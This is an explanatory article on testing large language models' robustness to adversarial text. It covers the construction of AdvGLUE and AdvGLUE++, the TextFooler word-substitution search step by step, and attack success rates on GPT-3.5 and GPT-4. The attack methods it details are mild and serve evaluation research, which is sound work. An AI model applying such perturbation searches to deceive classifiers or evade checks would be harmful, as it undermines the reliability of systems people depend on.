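# Robustness evaluation of large language models: why conventional adversarial benchmarks are costly and weakly targeted

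## What does it mean to test a language model's robustness?

A language model is robust if it keeps giving correct answers when its input changes in ways that shouldn't affect the answer. To test this, researchers take inputs with known correct answers, alter them slightly, and count how often the model gets them wrong. The idea comes from computer vision, where researchers found in the early 2010s that changes too small for a person to notice could make a neural network misclassify an image. Text has no real equivalent, because replacing even one word is visible and may change the meaning. A test on text therefore needs a rule for which changes count as harmless.

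An adversarial sample is an input altered slightly, with its correct answer unchanged, so that a model answers wrongly. Suppose a film review says "the plot is thin, the jokes fall flat and the ending is dull". A tester could make a character-level change, such as turning "flat" into "falt", or a word-level change, such as replacing "thin" with "slight". At the sentence level, the tester could rewrite the whole line as "with its slight plot and flat jokes, the film limps to a dull ending", or add a meaningless handle such as "@kx83vd" to the end. A human reader would call every version negative, so any version that a model calls positive is an adversarial sample for that model. Another model may still classify the same version correctly.

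In *An LLM Can Fool Itself*, Xu, Kong and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-3.5, a 2023 OpenAI model that newer systems have since overtaken. The model labelled "unfortunately, it's not silly fun unless you enjoy really bad movies" as positive when "bad" was changed to "bsad". It made the same mistake on another scathing line when a smiley, ":)", was added. The smiley may have changed the tone of the review, which raises a question of validity, meaning whether a careful human would still give the altered input its original label.

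All of these are wrong answers to harmless inputs, the kind of failure covered here. People also use "robustness" to mean resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to comply with a harmful request it should refuse. A separate body of research deals with jailbreaks, where the tester has no answer key and has to judge whether a reply is harmful.

### The GLUE tasks

The sentences that testers alter come mostly from GLUE (General Language Understanding Evaluation). *GLUE* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2018) combines nine English-language tasks already published by other researchers and averages the results into a single score. Five of the nine recur in robustness work because *Adversarial GLUE* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2021) uses them in AdvGLUE, an adversarial version of the collection. AdvGLUE omits tasks with too little data, as well as a test of grammatical acceptability,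 for which no well-defined automatic attack existed.

| Task | What the model receives | Possible answers | Training / test examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (Stanford Sentiment Treebank) | a sentence from a film review | positive, negative | 67,000 / 1,800 |
| QQP (Quora Question Pairs) | two questions from the website Quora | duplicate, not duplicate | 364,000 / 391,000 |
| MNLI (Multi-Genre Natural Language Inference) | a premise and a hypothesis | entailment, neutral, contradiction | 393,000 / 20,000 |
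| QNLI (Question-answering Natural Language Inference) | a question and a sentence from Wikipedia | the sentence contains the answer, or does not | 105,000 / 5,400 |
| RTE (Recognizing Textual Entailment) | two sentences drawn from news or Wikipedia | entailment, not entailment | 2,500 / 3,000 |

Entailment means that the hypothesis follows from the premise. "Three men are playing chess in a park" entails "people are in a park", contradicts "the park is empty", and is neutral towards "the men are brothers". MNLI has a matched half, with text from the same kinds of source as the training data, and a mismatched half, with text from other sources. Researchers often report the halves separately, so five tasks can produce six columns of results.

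### Fine-tuned classifiers and prompted models

When GLUE appeared, a strong system for these tasks usually specialised in one task. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *BERT*, took a network that had already learned general patterns from unlabelled text, added one output layer, and trained the result further on labelled examples of a single task. This further training, called fine-tuning, produces a separate classifier for each task. The classifier for SST-2 can output only "positive" or "negative".

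A large language model receives its task in the prompt. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced GPT-3, the prompt contained either an instruction alone (zero-shot) or an instruction with solved examples, typically 10 to 100 (few-shot), and the model's parameters were not updated. For SST-2, one instruction Xu and colleagues used was "Analyze the tone of this statement and respond with either 'positive' or 'negative'". The review came next, followed by "Answer:" for the model to complete.

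Unlike a fine-tuned classifier, a prompted model is always tested together with a particular prompt, and the choice of prompt can change the result greatly. Xu and colleagues gave AdvGLUE's altered QNLI items to Llama 2 7B, a small open model that Meta released in 2023. With a plain instruction, the alterations turned about 7% of the model's correct answers into wrong ones. With solved examples in the prompt, the figure was 58%. For GPT-3.5, it was about 24% with either prompt. Xu and colleagues guess that the examples confuse a model as small as Llama 2 7B, which is plausible, but they did not test it.

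Testers also have less access to GPT-3.5 than to BERT. BERT's parameters are public, so a tester can work out which words a classifier's answer depends on most and alter those. GPT-3.5 is a black box because OpenAI sells its replies but keeps its parameters private.

### Robustness as a worst case

Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, gave the definition that most of this work assumes, openly or not. For an input $x$ with correct label $y$, let $B(x)$ be the set of all permitted alterations of $x$, including $x$ itself. A model $f$ is robust at $x$ if

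$$\max_{\tilde{x} \in B(x)} \mathbf{1}[f(\tilde{x}) \neq y] = 0$$

The symbol $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 when the statement inside the brackets is true and 0 when it is false, so the maximum is 0 only if the model labels every single version correctly. Over a dataset of $N$ inputs, the share on which the model is robust is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\; \min_{\tilde{x} \in B(x_i)} \mathbf{1}[f(\tilde{x}) = y_i]$$

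The standard is deliberately strict. A model gets no credit for an input if it fails on one version of it, even if it handles a billion others correctly. Accuracy averaged over random typos would be a more lenient measure, but it shows how well a model handles accidental errors and reveals little about the failures a deliberate search could find.

The test then depends on what $B(x)$ contains. Jia and colleagues allowed a tester to replace every word at once, each with one of at most eight words of similar meaning, provided that the resulting text was not much less probable under a separate language model. Even under this modest rule, the median review in IMDB, a dataset of film reviews longer than those in SST-2, has $10^{31}$ permitted versions, and the largest count is $10^{271}$. A computer that checked a billion versions a second would need about 300 trillion years for the median review.

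Even a ten-word sentence has $9^{10}$ versions, or about 3.5 billion, if each word has eight substitutes. A tester can also limit how many words may change. *Quantifying Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (2022) measures robustness by a radius $r$, where the model must withstand every substitution of up to $r$ words. The number of candidates still grows exponentially with the number of words that may change, a difficulty that *SAFER* (2020) also raises at the start of its discussion. These counts cover only word substitutions, and nobody can list all the acceptable paraphrases of a sentence.

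When there are too many possible word substitutions to test individually, it is sometimes possible to prove that a model is robust to all of them. Jia and colleagues calculated bounds on a network's output that hold for every permitted substitution, and trained classifiers to keep those bounds tight. On IMDB, these classifiers reached 75% accuracy under adversarial substitutions, compared with 8% for normally trained models. However, they were small networks of older designs, and Wang and colleagues note in the AdvGLUE paper that the technique is hard to adapt to transformers, the architecture behind both BERT and today's large language models.

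In practice, testing a large language model's robustness means searching a tiny part of $B(x)$ for adversarial samples. Finding one proves that the model is not robust at $x$, but finding none is only weak evidence that it is, because a better search might have succeeded.

### Attack success rate and robust accuracy

Two numbers summarise such a search. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of inputs a model first answered correctly that it answers wrongly after alteration. If $x'$ is the altered version that the test supplies for $x$, and $D$ is the dataset, then

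$$\text{ASR} = \frac{\sum_{(x,y)\in D} \mathbf{1}[f(x') \neq y]\cdot\mathbf{1}[f(x)=y]}{\sum_{(x,y)\in D} \mathbf{1}[f(x)=y]}$$

Robust accuracy is the share of all inputs that the model answers correctly even after alteration. An input that the model gets wrong in its original form counts as a failure, because $B(x)$ includes the original.

Suppose a model answers 900 of 1,000 test sentences correctly. The tester alters those 900, and 225 of the answers become wrong. The attack success rate (ASR) is 225 out of 900, or 25%. The model still answers 675 of the 1,000 sentences correctly, so its robust accuracy is 67.5%. In general, robust accuracy equals the original accuracy multiplied by one minus the ASR, which here gives 0.90 × 0.75 = 0.675.

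ASR and robust accuracy can rank models in opposite orders. Suppose a weaker model answers only 600 of the sentences correctly and gets 90 of those wrong after they are altered. Its ASR is 15%, which looks better than 25%, but its robust accuracy is 51%, which is worse. In QQP, about 63% of the question pairs are not duplicates, so a program that always answered "not duplicate" would score about 63% on data with that balance. No alteration could change its answer, so its ASR would be zero. An ASR is therefore hard to interpret without the original accuracy, because a low one may come from a model that does the task poorly even on unaltered text.

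### Measuring how far a sentence has moved

Both numbers are valid only if the original label is still correct for the altered sentence. Checking this by hand is slow, so testers usually begin with a fidelity filter, which automatically discards altered inputs that differ too much from the original. Most of these filters use two measures.

The word modification rate is the percentage of words that the alteration changed. AdvGLUE discarded word-level samples with a rate above 15%. In the thirteen-word review line above, that limit would allow one changed word but not two, since changing two would give a rate of 15.4%.

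Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019) devised BERTScore for judging machine translations and image captions. It compares meaning instead of spelling. A BERT-type network turns each token (a word or piece of a word) into a list of numbers that reflects its context. The measure then pairs each token with its most similar counterpart in the other sentence, averages the similarities in each direction, and combines the two averages into one score.

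In practice, raw BERTScores fall in a narrow range, so small differences in a threshold can matter. Xu and colleagues used cut-offs between about 0.92 and 0.94 for sentence-level alterations. Neither BERTScore nor the word modification rate can establish that an alteration is valid. For example, inserting "not" into a long sentence barely changes the word modification rate but can reverse the correct answer.

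### Fixed sets and adaptive tests

The target model is the model whose robustness the tester wants to measure. In an adaptive test, the tester searches for new adversarial samples using the target's own responses. The tester can instead search against a different model, the surrogate, and then try the samples on the target. This works only to the extent that the samples transfer, meaning that a sample built against one model also succeeds against another.

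Because adversarial samples can transfer from one model to another, researchers can build a fixed adversarial set once and give it unchanged to every model. AdvGLUE, built against BERT-type surrogates, is the best-known example. People need to check each sentence by hand only once, running the test takes little compute, and every model gets the same questions. In an adaptive test, two models get different sentences, and a model may look robust only because the search for sentences that fool it worked poorly.

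Under the worst-case definition, though, a fixed set replaces the whole of $B(x)$ with one or a few versions chosen because other models failed on them. As long as the altered sentence is valid, any weakness that either kind of test finds is real. Both kinds can miss weaknesses, and a fixed set has the added disadvantage that its versions were chosen without reference to the target model.

Xu and colleagues argue that AdvGLUE and its successor AdvGLUE++ very probably fail to measure the real robustness of a target such as GPT-3.5, because they contain samples that were built against BERT-type models and open-source language models and affect the target only by transfer. They add that building such sets takes a great deal of computation, and that running the same attacks directly on a model of GPT-3.5's size would take a prohibitive amount. They propose replacing these benchmarks with PromptAttack,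 in which the target model itself writes the altered sentences.

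## How were AdvGLUE and AdvGLUE++ built?

AdvGLUE and AdvGLUE++ start with the same GLUE sentences and use several of the same attack methods, but the researchers attacked different surrogate models and discarded different amounts of the output. For AdvGLUE, Wang and colleagues discarded about nine in ten of the samples that their word-level searches found. AdvGLUE++ seems not to have been filtered this way, and it is more than seven times as large.

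### Source sentences and attack methods

Wang and colleagues built AdvGLUE from GLUE's development sets, the data researchers use to check a model while they are still working on it. They used all 872 sentences from SST-2 and all 277 pairs from RTE. The other tasks have much larger development sets (QQP's has about 40,000 pairs), so the team sampled 1,000 examples from each to save time.

AdvGLUE uses 14 methods, nearly all from earlier papers. Five change individual words, five rewrite or extend whole sentences, and four supply test questions that people wrote directly or produced from templates.

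A word-level method needs a model to attack, because it searches for the replacements that make that particular model fail. Wang and colleagues used three surrogates, all trained on GLUE: BERT, RoBERTa (a retrained version of BERT that saw more text) and an ensemble of RoBERTa models. The five word-level methods differ mainly in where their replacements come from:

- TextBugger makes typos. It inserts a space, deletes a letter, swaps two letters, or puts in a neighbouring key or a lookalike such as a zero for an "o".
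- TextFooler uses near-synonyms.
- BERT-ATTACK uses words that BERT predicts would fit the context.
- SememePSO takes substitutes from HowNet, a database that breaks word meanings down into basic units, and improves a population of 60 candidate sentences together.
- CompAttack combines typos, dictionary substitutes and context-based substitutes, and uses the surrogate's parameters to choose among them.

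### How a word-level search works

TextFooler is a good example because its search is simple and several later methods resemble it. Jin, Jin and colleagues designed it in *Is BERT Really Robust?* (2019) for a tester who cannot see inside a model but can send it any text and read its predicted label and its confidence in each label.

The search first measures how much each word matters. Let $X$ be the sentence, $Y$ its correct label, and $F_Y(X)$ the model's confidence in that label. The importance of word $w_i$ is the confidence that the model loses when the word disappears:

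$$I_{w_i} = F_Y(X) - F_Y(X_{\setminus w_i})$$

Here $X_{\setminus w_i}$ is the sentence without $w_i$. If the deletion alone is enough to change the predicted label, the score also includes the model's gain in confidence in the new label. The full procedure is as follows:

1. Delete each word in turn, query the model, and rank the words by importance. Drop function words such as "the" and "when" from the ranking, since replacing them tends to ruin the grammar.
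2. Take the most important remaining word and list up to 50 near-synonyms. TextFooler finds these in a table that represents each word as a vector, and accepts a word only if its cosine similarity to the original (a measure of how closely two vectors point the same way) is high enough. The usual threshold is 0.7, which Wang and colleagues raised to 0.8 for SST-2.
3. Remove any candidate that is a different part of speech. Put each of the others into the sentence, and remove those that move the meaning of the whole sentence too far, as judged by a separate network that compares sentences.
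4. Query the model with every version that is left.
5. If any version changes the label, return the one closest in meaning to the original and stop.
6. If none does, keep the substitute that lowers the model's confidence the most, and go back to step 2 with the next word. If the words run out, the search has failed.

Much of the attack's effect comes from the ranking in step 1. When Jin and colleagues attacked BERT directly on short film reviews, its accuracy fell from 86% to 11.5%. When they replaced the same proportion of words in each review but in random order, accuracy fell only to 68.3%.

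To see how the queries add up, take the thirteen-word review "the plot is thin, the jokes fall flat and the ending is dull". Six of its words are function words, which leaves seven to replace. Suppose "dull" is the most important word and "flat" the next, and all 50 candidates pass the checks each time.

| Stage of the search | New queries | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Classify the original sentence | 1 | 1 |
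| Delete each of the 13 words in turn | 13 | 14 |
| Try 50 substitutes for "dull" | 50 | 64 |
| Try 50 substitutes for "flat" | 50 | 114 |
| Try 50 substitutes for each of the other five words | 250 | 364 |

The 364 queries are a maximum, because many candidates fail the checks in step 3 and the search often succeeds before it reaches the last word. Against BERT, Jin and colleagues needed 60 queries on average when they altered eight-word hypotheses, 166 for film reviews of about 20 words, and 1,134 for IMDB reviews of about 215 words, or about five to eight queries per word.

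The number of queries grows roughly in proportion to length because the search is greedy, meaning it chooses the best replacement for one word before considering another. Trying every combination of replacements for the seven words would take $51^7$ queries, or about 900 billion. However, a greedy search can easily miss two substitutes that fool a model together but don't look promising alone.

Li, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *BERT-ATTACK*, kept the same greedy search but changed how it proposes words. To measure each word's importance, they mask it instead of deleting it. They then run BERT once on the original sentence to get likely words for every position, so the suggestions take account of context. On IMDB, BERT-ATTACK averaged 454 queries, against TextFooler's 1,134, and left BERT with slightly lower accuracy. However, BERT often proposes an antonym as readily as a synonym, since "good"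 and "bad" fit the same gap, so for sentiment tasks Li and colleagues remove antonyms with a dictionary. The results can still read oddly, as in one BERT-ATTACK item in AdvGLUE that turns "far less funny" into "far smaller funny".

Both searches depend on confidence scores. If a model returned only the word "negative", a substitute that nearly worked would look the same in step 6 as one that had no effect.

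### Sentence-level alterations and human-written items

Three of the sentence-level methods rewrite the sentence. SCPN, a neural network, paraphrases a sentence to fit a given grammatical pattern, and Wang and colleagues gave it the ten most common patterns from a large collection of paraphrases. T3 encodes the sentence as a vector, adjusts the vector until the surrogate fails, and turns the result back into text. AdvFever applies 23 fixed rewriting rules that should preserve meaning. These rules rarely succeeded. On SST-2, their success rate was 0.57%, compared with 97.69% for T3, and none of the AdvFever samples for QNLI or QQP passed the later checks.

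The two other sentence-level methods keep the original wording and add distracting text. One, from the earlier test suite StressTest, appends tautologies such as "and true is true". The other, from the suite CheckList, inserts random web addresses and user handles. Unlike TextFooler, neither method has to search for the right words.

The human-written items come from four existing sources. CheckList supplies templates that test negation and the order of events, such as a review saying that the writer used to find a film annoying but now finds it perfect. StressTest supplies problems that require reasoning about numbers. ANLI supplies sentence pairs that people wrote to fool a model. Researchers retrained the model on those pairs, and the writers then tried again with harder ones. AdvSQuAD supplies sentences that share words with a question and look like an answer but don't answer it.

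These human-written items are not alterations of GLUE sentences, so most have no unaltered version for comparison. A model may fail on one simply because the question is hard, so the items are adversarial only in a looser sense.

### Filtering the samples

The samples from the word-level searches and the three rewriting methods then went through three checks. The first check, for transfer, kept a sample that Wang and colleagues had built against one surrogate only if it also fooled the other two. They wanted weaknesses that several models share, reasoning that a flaw peculiar to one model would be of little use in judging another. But two of the three surrogates were forms of RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, so the check selects for weaknesses common to one family of models.

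Wang and colleagues then filtered the samples for fidelity. They applied the 15% limit on changed words to the word-level samples. For rewritten sentences, they kept the samples from each method with the highest BERTScore similarity to their originals.

The 15% limit is tight for short sentences. If the search on the thirteen-word review fails on "dull", any later success will normally require changing a second word, which exceeds the limit. Up to 300 of the 364 queries could then go to samples that the limit excludes. When Jin and colleagues attacked BERT on short film reviews, TextFooler changed 16.7% of the words on average, which is also over the limit. In one of their examples, a twelve-word review, it replaced "contrived situations" with "engineered circumstances" and "totally" with "fully". Those three changes affect 25% of the words, so the sample would not have qualified for AdvGLUE.

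For the final step, human review, Wang and colleagues recruited workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and trained them on 20 ordinary GLUE examples. Only those who got at least 85% right could continue. Out of 100 candidates per task, 70 qualified for SST-2 but only 33 for MNLI. Five workers labelled each altered sample, and Wang and colleagues kept it if at least four chose its original label. Samples could contain typos and bad grammar as long as the workers still agreed on the answer.

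The transfer check removed the most samples. Of every 100 word-level samples that fooled a surrogate on SST-2, about 62 failed to fool the other two, 16 broke the 15% word limit, the workers rejected 12, and 10 survived. On MNLI, the transfer check removed about 41 of every 100, the word limit removed about 39, and fewer than 6 survived.

Wang and colleagues did not apply these steps to the distractions or the human-written items, reasoning that the items were valid by definition or that people had already checked them. They added enough of these items for each method to contribute a similar number to the set.

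### The finished set

Wang and colleagues kept 4,978 of the AdvGLUE items as a hidden test set and published the other 738 as a development set. Other researchers have to upload their model to a website to have it scored on the hidden items. This works much better for an open model such as BERT than for one whose parameters are private.

| Task | Word-level | Rewritten sentence | Added distraction | Human-written | Total |
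|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 731 | 211 | 320 | 158 | 1,420 |
| QQP | 320 | 37 | 0 | 65 | 422 |
| MNLI | 874 | 217 | 386 | 387 | 1,864 |
| QNLI | 453 | 159 | 219 | 137 | 968 |
| RTE | 168 | 48 | 88 | 0 | 304 |
| All tasks | 2,546 | 672 | 1,013 | 747 | 4,978 |

Word-level changes make up about half of the AdvGLUE test set, and typos alone account for 933 items. The distractions and human-written items, 1,760 in total (35%), did not come from a search against any of the three surrogates. The criticism that AdvGLUE's samples were built against BERT-type models therefore applies fully to only about two-thirds of the test set.

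Once AdvGLUE existed, other researchers could reuse it instead of building their own set. *PromptRobust* (2023), a study of the effects of altering the instruction in a prompt, also tested altered inputs, using AdvGLUE's sentences on the grounds that generating new ones is expensive and slow.

### What the set showed in 2021

The original AdvGLUE results are dated because they cover fine-tuned classifiers from before ChatGPT. ELECTRA-Large, one of the strongest at the time, averaged 93.16 on the ordinary GLUE tasks and 41.69 on AdvGLUE. BERT-Large fell from 85.76 to 33.68. DeBERTa-Large did best of the six models on AdvGLUE but still dropped from 92.67 to 60.86. The most successful robustness training method raised RoBERTa-Large's AdvGLUE average only slightly, from 50.21 to 53.71.

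Some of these scores are below chance. ELECTRA-Large got 23% on RTE, where guessing would get about 50%, and BERT-Large was below chance on every task. A model that simply couldn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones would score near chance, but scores this far below it are expected when testers choose items because similar models get them wrong.

ELECTRA-Large was not one of the surrogates, yet it scored lower than RoBERTa-Large, a newly trained copy of one. Wang and colleagues take this as evidence that their samples transfer across model designs. The result supports transfer among the classifiers of that period, although ELECTRA is still a BERT-sized network fine-tuned on the same data.

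The 51-point drop is not an attack success rate, because the GLUE average covers the complete development sets, whereas AdvGLUE combines a selection of altered sentences with human-written items that were never in GLUE. Those human-written items lowered the scores. DeBERTa-Large did worse on every type of item that skipped the filters than on any type that passed through them. It correctly answered 75% of the items with typos and between 57% and 68% of the other filtered items, but only 47% of the distractions and 23% of ANLI's human-written pairs, which were not filtered.

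### AdvGLUE++

*DecodingTrust* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) assessed GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eight aspects of trustworthiness, including robustness. Its first author, Boxin Wang, was also first author of the AdvGLUE paper. AdvGLUE's searches had targeted BERT-type classifiers, and the team built AdvGLUE++ to find out whether samples built against newer models would be harder for the two GPT models.

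They replaced the old surrogates with three open models that generate text:

- Alpaca 7B is a version of Meta's LLaMA 7B whose developers fine-tuned it on data they had obtained by prompting GPT-3.5.
- Vicuna 13B comes from the larger LLaMA 13B, which its developers fine-tuned on conversations that users had shared online.
- StableVicuna 13B is Vicuna after further training on human feedback.

These are much closer to GPT-3.5 than BERT is, both in how they work and, for Alpaca at least, in what they learned from.

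The source sentences were the same as before, including the samples of 1,000 from the larger tasks. Wang, Chen and colleagues ran only word-level attacks: TextBugger, TextFooler, BERT-ATTACK, SememePSO and SemAttack. SemAttack looks for substitutes close to the original word in the model's internal representation, and uses the model's gradients (which show how small changes to the input would affect the output) to find the best combination. It therefore needs full access to the model and could not run directly on GPT-3.5.

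A fine-tuned BERT has an output layer with one number for each label, and the original searches try to lower the number for the correct label. A text-generating model has no such layer, so Wang, Chen and colleagues gave the surrogate a prompt containing the task and the sentence, and measured the probability it assigned to each permitted answer, such as "positive" or "negative", as the next thing to write. The search then looks for substitutes that make a wrong answer more probable than the right one. Methods such as TextFooler can otherwise work as they did against BERT.

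AdvGLUE++ contains 42,017 altered inputs: 11,484 built against Alpaca, 12,124 against Vicuna and 18,409 against StableVicuna. QNLI and QQP alone account for 63% of the total. The StableVicuna searches produced 7,734 samples for QNLI. Five methods applied once each to 1,000 source pairs could produce at most 5,000, so some pairs must appear in several versions from the same method, unless the team used more source pairs than they describe.

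Wang, Chen and colleagues don't mention using any of AdvGLUE's three checks to build AdvGLUE++: a rule that a sample must fool more than one surrogate, a limit on the share of changed words, and human review of the labels. The attack methods have some safeguards, such as TextFooler's comparison of sentence meanings, but AdvGLUE's filters still removed most of the samples that had passed them.

| | AdvGLUE (2021) | AdvGLUE++ (2023) |
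|---|---|---|
| Source | GLUE development sets, five tasks, plus human-written items | GLUE development sets, five tasks |
| Methods | 5 word-level, 5 sentence-level, 4 human-written | 5 word-level |
| Surrogates | BERT, RoBERTa, RoBERTa ensemble | Alpaca 7B, Vicuna 13B, StableVicuna 13B |
| Must fool the other surrogates | yes, except distractions and human-written items | none described |
| Limit on changed words | 15%, for word-level samples | none described |
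| Human check of labels | five workers per sample, with the same exceptions | none described |
| Size | 4,978 hidden items, 738 public | 42,017 |

The difference in size comes largely from these omissions. If AdvGLUE's checks removed the same share of samples from each task in AdvGLUE++ as they did in 2021, about 2,600 of the 42,017 would remain. The true number could be quite different, because AdvGLUE++ used other surrogate models and nobody has reported running the checks on it.

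## Do samples built against other models fool large language models?

Samples built against other models do fool large language models, though less reliably than they fool the models they were built against. AdvGLUE's samples, which were built against BERT-type classifiers, turned about a quarter of GPT-3.5's correct answers into wrong ones. For AdvGLUE++, whose surrogate models are closer to GPT-3.5, one paper reports an attack success rate of about 7%, while another reports that GPT-3.5 got 40% to 51% of the items wrong. Most of that gap comes from how the two teams counted. Nearly all the detailed evidence concerns models from 2023.

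### The scores behind the complaint

Xu and colleagues ran both sets on two sizes of Llama 2 and on GPT-3.5, and averaged the results over several prompts for each task. These are their attack success rates (ASRs), in percent:

| Set and target | SST-2 | QQP | MNLI matched | MNLI mismatched | RTE | QNLI | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvGLUE, Llama 2 7B | 47.84 | 8.66 | 62.25 | 61.40 | 13.92 | 31.42 | 37.58 |
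| AdvGLUE, Llama 2 13B | 47.17 | 20.08 | 53.29 | 57.89 | 16.12 | 49.98 | 40.76 |
| AdvGLUE, GPT-3.5 | 33.04 | 14.76 | 25.30 | 34.79 | 23.12 | 22.03 | 25.51 |
| AdvGLUE++, Llama 2 7B | 13.64 | 3.86 | 15.50 | 16.81 | 1.63 | 7.19 | 9.77 |
| AdvGLUE++, Llama 2 13B | 11.82 | 8.71 | 11.90 | 16.91 | 2.46 | 10.35 | 10.36 |
| AdvGLUE++, GPT-3.5 | 5.24 | 8.68 | 6.73 | 10.05 | 4.17 | 4.95 | 6.64 |

The ASR of AdvGLUE's word-level samples would be 100% on its three surrogates, because the set's builders kept only samples that fooled all three. The steep fall to 25.5% for GPT-3.5 is unsurprising, because GPT-3.5 differs from BERT in both design and training data. *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2019), a survey from before GPT-3, had already found that attacks on text become much less effective when testers transfer them to a model that differs in either.

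Still, one in four is a high failure rate, especially as human reviewers had checked most of the sentences. This table contradicts the claim that AdvGLUE's samples don't fool large language models. Xu and colleagues are more convincing when they argue that the samples miss many failures, since their own method, in which the target model writes the altered sentences, reached an ASR of 48.3% on GPT-3.5.

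As on QNLI, Llama 2 7B's results depended heavily on the prompt. Its ASR on AdvGLUE's matched MNLI items ranged from 35% to 90%, so the three-point difference between the averages for the two sizes of Llama 2 means little.

### GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in *DecodingTrust*

Jindong Wang and colleagues tested ChatGPT's robustness in February 2023, and Xu and colleagues cite that work as evidence that transferred samples can fool large language models. A few months later, *DecodingTrust*, by Wang, Chen and colleagues, reported a more detailed test of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on the AdvGLUE test set, the corresponding unaltered GLUE sentences, and AdvGLUE++. It used the same March 2023 version of GPT-3.5 as Xu and colleagues, so a change in the model can't explain why the two papers differ.

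The prompts contained an instruction but no solved examples. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, with AdvGLUE++ divided by surrogate.

| Target and items | SST-2 | QQP | MNLI matched | MNLI mismatched | RTE | QNLI | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, unaltered | 87.4 | 91.9 | 83.0 | 81.2 | 94.4 | 87.8 | 87.6 |
| GPT-4, AdvGLUE | 69.9 | 92.2 | 70.0 | 68.0 | 88.8 | 80.2 | 78.2 |
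| GPT-4, AdvGLUE++ (Alpaca) | 77.2 | 23.1 | 65.7 | 61.7 | 48.6 | 57.5 | 55.6 |
| GPT-4, AdvGLUE++ (Vicuna) | 84.6 | 68.8 | 47.4 | 31.5 | 45.3 | 76.4 | 59.0 |
| GPT-4, AdvGLUE++ (StableVicuna) | 78.6 | 51.0 | 71.4 | 61.9 | 51.8 | 65.4 | 63.3 |
| GPT-3.5, unaltered | 84.2 | 85.4 | 68.1 | 72.9 | 85.9 | 78.3 | 79.1 |
| GPT-3.5, AdvGLUE | 62.6 | 82.0 | 57.7 | 53.0 | 81.9 | 67.0 | 67.4 |
| GPT-3.5, AdvGLUE++ (Alpaca) | 64.9 | 24.6 | 53.4 | 52.0 | 46.2 | 54.2 | 49.2 |
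| GPT-3.5, AdvGLUE++ (Vicuna) | 72.9 | 70.6 | 22.9 | 19.7 | 45.3 | 71.1 | 50.4 |
| GPT-3.5, AdvGLUE++ (StableVicuna) | 70.6 | 56.4 | 62.6 | 52.9 | 56.3 | 59.6 | 59.7 |

GPT-4 lost about 9 points on AdvGLUE and GPT-3.5 about 12, while the best model on the benchmark's public leaderboard lost 27, falling from 92.7% to 65.8%. The GPT models' smaller losses are consistent with adversarial samples working less well outside the family of models that testers built them against, although the GPT models may also be more robust in general.

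Ordinary noise doesn't explain the losses on AdvGLUE. In a separate test, Wang, Chen and colleagues added common misspellings and extra spaces to the 872 SST-2 development sentences. GPT-4's score fell by 0.6 points and GPT-3.5's by 1.3, compared with 17.5 and 21.6 points on AdvGLUE's SST-2 items. The comparison is imperfect because AdvGLUE also contains rewritten sentences and distractions, and its source sentences seem harder. GPT-4 scored 94.4% on the full development set but only 87.4% on the unaltered sentences behind AdvGLUE, perhaps because a search succeeds most easily on reviews that are already borderline between positive and negative. Even so, the difference between the losses in the two tests is large enough to suggest that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 share some of the weaknesses that the searches found in BERT-type models.

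*PromptRobust* reports that GPT-4 scored 66.9% on AdvGLUE and 81.5% on ordinary GLUE sentences. The ordinary sentences were a separate sample, so some of the 15-point drop may come from AdvGLUE's harder source sentences and not from the alterations made to them.

Wang, Chen and colleagues also broke down their AdvGLUE results by attack method. Here they counted every wrong answer as a success for the attack, including those the model would have got wrong anyway. On this measure, word-level alterations succeeded 19.8% of the time against GPT-4 and sentence-level alterations 31.6%. For GPT-3.5, the figures were 27.5% and 42.3%. They concluded that sentence-level alterations transfer better.

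That conclusion is doubtful, because the sentence-level group includes AdvGLUE's added distractions, which were not found by searching against a surrogate model. Tautologies had a 37.2% success rate against GPT-4, and addresses and handles 33.3%, so neither result is evidence of transfer. T3, a rewriting method that does search against a surrogate, reached 22.6%, close to the word-level average. TextBugger's typos reached only 9.4%, below GPT-4's 12.4% error rate on unaltered sentences. Typos found by attacking BERT-type models may have had almost no effect on GPT-4.

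Warning the models that someone might have altered the text barely changed GPT-4's score, which was 78.4% with the warning and 78.2% without it. GPT-3.5's score fell from 67.4% to 64.1% with the warning. Its share of answers outside the permitted options also rose from 2.1% to 9.8%, and these answers often said that a sentence was jumbled or unclear.

AdvGLUE++ lowered average scores much further than AdvGLUE, as Wang, Chen and colleagues had hoped when they chose newer surrogates, but the effect varied by task. On SST-2, both GPT models did better on AdvGLUE++ than on AdvGLUE, whichever surrogate the samples came from. Much of the fall in the average comes from QQP and RTE, where the model judges how two texts are related and changing a word in one can easily change the correct answer. GPT-4 scored 23% on the QQP items built against Alpaca, far below the 50% expected from random guessing,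 so some of those changes may well have made the original label wrong.

Some of the more dramatic results also rest on very few sentences. Wang, Chen and colleagues highlight a 100% success rate for BERT-ATTACK against GPT-3.5, using samples built against Vicuna for the mismatched half of MNLI. Other rates for the same task and surrogate include 38.46% (5 of 13), 76.47% (13 of 17) and 81.82% (9 of 11). They don't give the number of sentences behind the 100%, but it is probably just as small.

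### Why the two papers disagree about AdvGLUE++

Xu and colleagues filtered AdvGLUE++ with AdvGLUE's 15% limit on changed words. When the filter rejected a sample, they replaced it with the original sentence and still included it when calculating the attack success rate (ASR). Since the ASR covers only inputs the model first answered correctly, a restored original nearly always counts as a failed attack.

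The reported ASR is therefore roughly the product of two numbers:

$$\text{reported ASR} \approx p \times s$$

Here $p$ is the share of samples that pass the filter, and $s$ is the share of those samples that fool the model. The product would be about 6.7% if a sixth of the samples passed and 40% of those fooled GPT-3.5, and 6.5% if half passed and 13% of those fooled it. Xu and colleagues report only the product, so we cannot tell from their 6.64% how well the samples that passed transfer. That figure is also not comparable with the 25.51% for AdvGLUE, which they did not filter again.

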